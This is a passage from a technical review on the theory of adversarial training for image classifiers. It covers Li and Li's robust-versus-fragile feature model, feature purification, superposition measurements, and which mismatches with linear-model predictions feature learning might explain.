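The two-stage procedure works only if ordinary training finds the features that a robust predictor needs. In the multi-index model, some of the $k$ relevant features may be fragile. Robust training of the output weights can ignore those, but it can't add a robust feature that the first layer never learned.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, built a model in which ordinary training misses the robust features. A feature is robust if it still predicts the label after any allowed perturbation, a criterion also used in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Each image consists of $P$ patches, and each class has one robust and one fragile feature. A few patches contain the robust feature, such as a cat's ears, at high strength α. Most contain the fragile feature, such as faint fur texture, at low strength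 β, and all have Gaussian noise. The attacker can erase a fragile feature or replace it with that of another class, but can only weaken a robust one.

The learner is a two-layer convolutional network whose activation is zero for negative inputs, cubic for small positive ones and linear for large ones. Let $A$ and $B$ be the strengths with which a filter has learned the robust and fragile features. Early in ordinary training, up to a shared constant, they grow as

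$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^2\sum_{\text{robust patches}}\alpha^3,\qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=B^2\sum_{\text{fragile patches}}\beta^3 .$$

In Li and Li's simulation, each image has one robust patch with $\alpha=2$ and 15 fragile patches with $\beta=1$, so the sums are 8 and 15. A feature grows faster as it becomes stronger, so the fragile feature's modest advantage becomes decisive. If $A$ and $B$ start equal, then under these equations $B$ increases sharply when $A$ has only slightly more than doubled. The network then fits the training data using the fragile feature, the gradient shrinks, and $A$ stays small. With a linear activation, the two strengths would instead grow in the constant ratio of 2 to 15.

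Adversarial training begins the same way, because the attack has little effect while the network's responses are small. Once the network relies on the fragile feature, the attack erases it from the training images and $B$ stops growing. With the simulation's budget of 1.2, the robust patch keeps a strength of $2-1.2=0.8$. Its sum falls from 8 to about 0.5, so $A$ grows more slowly, but it eventually overtakes $B$. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then rose.

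Li and Li proved results for both ordinary and adversarial training, assuming high-dimensional patches, a small learning rate and a one-step attack during training. With ordinary training, the network fits the training set and has almost no clean test error, but its robust error is nearly 100%. One perturbation that swaps fragile features between classes fools this network without using its weights, which might explain why attacks often transfer between networks. With adversarial training, the network has almost no robust test error against any perturbation within the budget.

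These results explain why ordinary training isn't robust, which some linear models can't. Li and Li point out that with two Gaussian classes and an ℓ2 attack, ordinary and adversarial training of a linear classifier converge to the same direction, so ordinary training should already be robust. But their own model has no lasting conflict between robustness and clean accuracy, because every image contains a perfectly reliable robust feature, so it doesn't predict how clean error should grow with the attack budget.

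Allen-Zhu and Li's *Feature Purification* (2020) gives a different account of what adversarial training removes. It studies two-class problems with sparse coding data, in which each input combines a few features from a large dictionary. In this account, ordinary training gives a hidden unit a useful feature plus a small mixture of many others, and adversarial training removes the mixture.

A small calculation shows why such mixtures could matter. Suppose a unit's weight vector is the sum of one feature and 0.02 times each of 2,500 others, where all the features have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The 2,500 small terms add up to a vector that also has length 1. If an input contains ten of those other features with random signs, they typically shift the unit's pre-activation by about 0.06. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can shift the pre-activation by 0.5 by perturbing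 the input along the whole mixture.

The two accounts differ on whether robustness can reduce clean accuracy. In Li and Li's account, fragile features are real patterns in the data that help predict the label, so a network that stops using them can lose clean accuracy if its robust features are less reliable. In the other account, the mixture in the weights is a by-product of training, and removing it discards no useful information. Networks trained on photographs may have both fragile features and mixtures in their weights.

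### Measurements in trained networks

The idea that networks use fragile but predictive features comes largely from a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), the 2019 paper showed that attackers can directly exploit such features, and researchers have widely accepted its theory.

Li and Li adapted its method to follow features during training. For each image, they searched for another input that produced nearly the same hidden representation in a reference network. They treated the new images as carrying fragile features if the reference network had ordinary training, and robust features if it had adversarial training. They then measured how well other networks classified each set as training progressed.

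On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, networks learned mostly fragile features during ordinary training. Adversarial training suppressed these and strengthened the robust ones. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment defines robust features as whatever an adversarially trained network represents, so another adversarially trained network should do well on them whether or not the theory is correct. The proof also requires robust features to be strong and rare, and fragile ones to be weak and common, which the experiment doesn't show for photographs.

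Crawford and colleagues argue that the theory of fragile features is incomplete because some adversarial examples don't use predictive features at all. They propose separating these from the examples that do, and use an ensemble of networks to measure how much a perturbation manipulates fragile features. They also use this distinction to re-examine why ordinary training on datasets built from robust features gives less robustness than adversarial training, a gap that shouldn't exist if fragile features in the data were the whole problem.

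A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis reported in 2025 that adversarial examples exploit these overlaps and that adversarial training reduces them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that this happens because adversarial training drops fragile features, so the network has fewer features to store and less need to overlap them.

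In the paper, the dropped features had overlapped more with others, on average, than the retained ones. The retained features tended to form pairs that point in opposite directions, which minimizes interference between features. The strongest evidence comes from artificial data in which the researchers decided in advance which features were fragile, and the network dropped exactly those. This avoids the circular definition in the image experiments, but only for the artificial data.

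If adversarially trained networks store fewer features, their kernels might also depend on fewer directions, but Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel measurements conflict with those of Loo and colleagues on this point.

### Which mismatches feature learning can explain

Feature learning clearly invalidates two assumptions behind the exact formulas, Gaussian equivalence and attack directions that don't depend on the data, but this doesn't mean that it reverses the predictions. The table separates mismatches that evidence ties to learned features from those where the link is only suspected.

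| Linear prediction | Role of feature learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training penalizes the weight norm | Irrelevant for the norm itself, but shown to break local linearity in a small network | Fixed random features already replace the weight norm with the input gradient, while a trained filter caused catastrophic overfitting |
| Clean error is flat at small budgets, then rises faster and faster | Suspected | Networks may drop groups of fragile features at different budgets, but nobody has compared learned and frozen features across budgets |
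| Adversarial training helps clean error on small samples and hurts on large ones | Irrelevant to the known explanations | Models with fixed features can produce either order, depending on label noise and the attack |
| More data can hurt under a strong attack | Suspected | A network might learn features that survive the attack, but nobody has tested this at such budgets |
| The double-descent peak moves as ε grows | Suspected | Learned features change how many parameters a network needs to fit its data, but the width experiments used only one budget |
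| Many features per example raise robust error | Suspected | Trained units can avoid the extra sensitivity of random ones, but tuned regularization also removes much of the harm |

Robust overfitting also occurs without learned features, but feature learning may affect how it happens. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* cites a 2025 analysis, also by Li and Li, in which a network that learns features memorizes training examples, which creates a gap between robust accuracy on the training data and on the test data.

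The width prediction also depends on how the learning rate changes with width. Ba and colleagues proved that with a step of constant size, the benefit of one step of feature learning disappears as the number of hidden units per input dimension goes to infinity. With a step that grows like $\sqrt N$, the features keep changing substantially as the network widens. One network can therefore learn its features while another of the same width keeps them nearly fixed, and readers can't tell which happened in a width experiment if it reports only the number of parameters.

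A controlled test would adversarially train the same two-layer network at many widths, with the first layer either frozen at random weights or trained, using the same data and tuning regularization separately for each case. If robust error rose with width only when the first layer was frozen, feature learning would explain why wide networks depart from the random features curves. If tuning removed the rise in both cases, regularization would be enough to explain the departure.
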